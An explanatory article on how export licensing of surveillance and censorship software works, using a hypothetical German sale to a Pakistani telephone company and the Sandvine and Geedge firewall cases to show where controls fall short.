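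A German company wants to sell software to a Pakistani telephone company through a dealer in Dubai. The software lets investigators search customers' records by name or number and map their contacts. Members of the Wassenaar Arrangement added such software to their export control list in 2019, so the German company needs an export license.

The telephone company signs an end-use statement that names it as the user, gives the purpose as "lawful interception" and promises not to resell the software without permission. The exporter sends this with the contract and technical details to Germany's export office, BAFA. BAFA considers sanctions, human rights in Pakistan, the stated use and the risk that somebody will divert the software. It must also check whether another EU country has recently refused a nearly identical sale and, if so, consult that country. It can then refuse the license, grant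 it, or grant it with conditions. An individual license lasts up to two years.

The stated purpose could be true, since Pakistan requires telephone companies to install an interception system. But Amnesty International found that Pakistan's system can monitor more than four million people at once, about 2% of the population, and a licensing officer could reasonably ask why criminal investigations need that capacity. Amnesty also reports that senior intelligence officers have had unlimited access without a warrant since 2024, and that court records show no warrant for the stored information. A licensing officer who checked only the telephone company's signature would not learn about the system's capacity or the warrantless access.

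After approving an export license, the authority has little way to check whether the promise is kept. The software is in another country, on equipment the buyer controls, and the buyer's own government may be the one breaking the promise.

### How often governments refuse

Few figures on surveillance export licenses are available. In 2017, a group of journalists led by the Dutch news site De Correspondent published data from 17 EU countries on surveillance exports since 2014. These countries had granted at least 317 licenses and refused 14, a refusal rate of about 4%. Nearly 30% of the licenses were for exports to countries that the research group Freedom House rated "not free". The other 11 member states, including France and Italy, did not provide data.

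A refusal rate may be low partly because companies don't propose sales they expect to be refused. The rate also doesn't measure how large or dangerous each sale was. To improve the record, the 2021 regulation requires annual figures on applications for cyber-surveillance items, including the countries involved and the decisions. But when Amnesty asked about exports to Pakistan, the German and Canadian licensing authorities acknowledged its letters without answering its questions.

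### Sales that licenses don't reach

China does not belong to the Wassenaar Arrangement, and a European refusal to license an export would not stop Geedge from selling abroad. China has its own export law, but that law is meant to protect China's security and interests, and Geedge presents its foreign business as part of the government's Belt and Road Initiative.

When a supplier of censorship technology leaves a country, another can quickly replace it, as happened in Pakistan. The first version of Pakistan's national firewall, from 2018, used technology from Sandvine, a Canadian company. Sandvine left in 2023, and The Globe and Mail reports that Geedge soon took over, apparently reusing some of Sandvine's equipment. Sandvine, now called AppLogic Networks, said it was not aware of Geedge and that any reused hardware was off-the-shelf. In February 2024, the United States put Sandvine on a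 trade blacklist for helping governments censor and monitor the web. The company left several dozen countries, promised to concentrate on democracies and came off the list that October.

The blacklist changed one company's behavior, which is more than most measures against Geedge have done. It may also have protected people in countries where no replacement was ready, but Pakistan's government ended up with a more capable firewall.

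Sales through other countries also weaken controls. A dealer in Dubai can promise a European authority that it won't resell a product, but the United Arab Emirates isn't a Wassenaar member and may not enforce the promise. American law claims control over many American products even after a foreign buyer transfers them to someone else, while European law depends more on the original end-use statement.

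Export licenses also don't generally cover published research and software, because Wassenaar exempts basic scientific research and software in the public domain. Anyone may therefore send libprotoident to China. Removing the exemption would hinder the university researchers who test firewalls and develop circumvention tools, and a government laboratory could still download the software anonymously.

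TSG's source code is now public too, but rebuilding it took a team from several universities. Most governments that want a national firewall would still need a company to install it and keep it working. Geedge's offer to Myanmar included three years of monthly updates and visits by engineers, after which the ministry was expected to buy more support. Circumvention tools change often, so a firewall without updates would gradually miss more of them. Export controls on updates and technical help could therefore matter more than controls on the original sale, at least where the supplier's government is willing to impose them.
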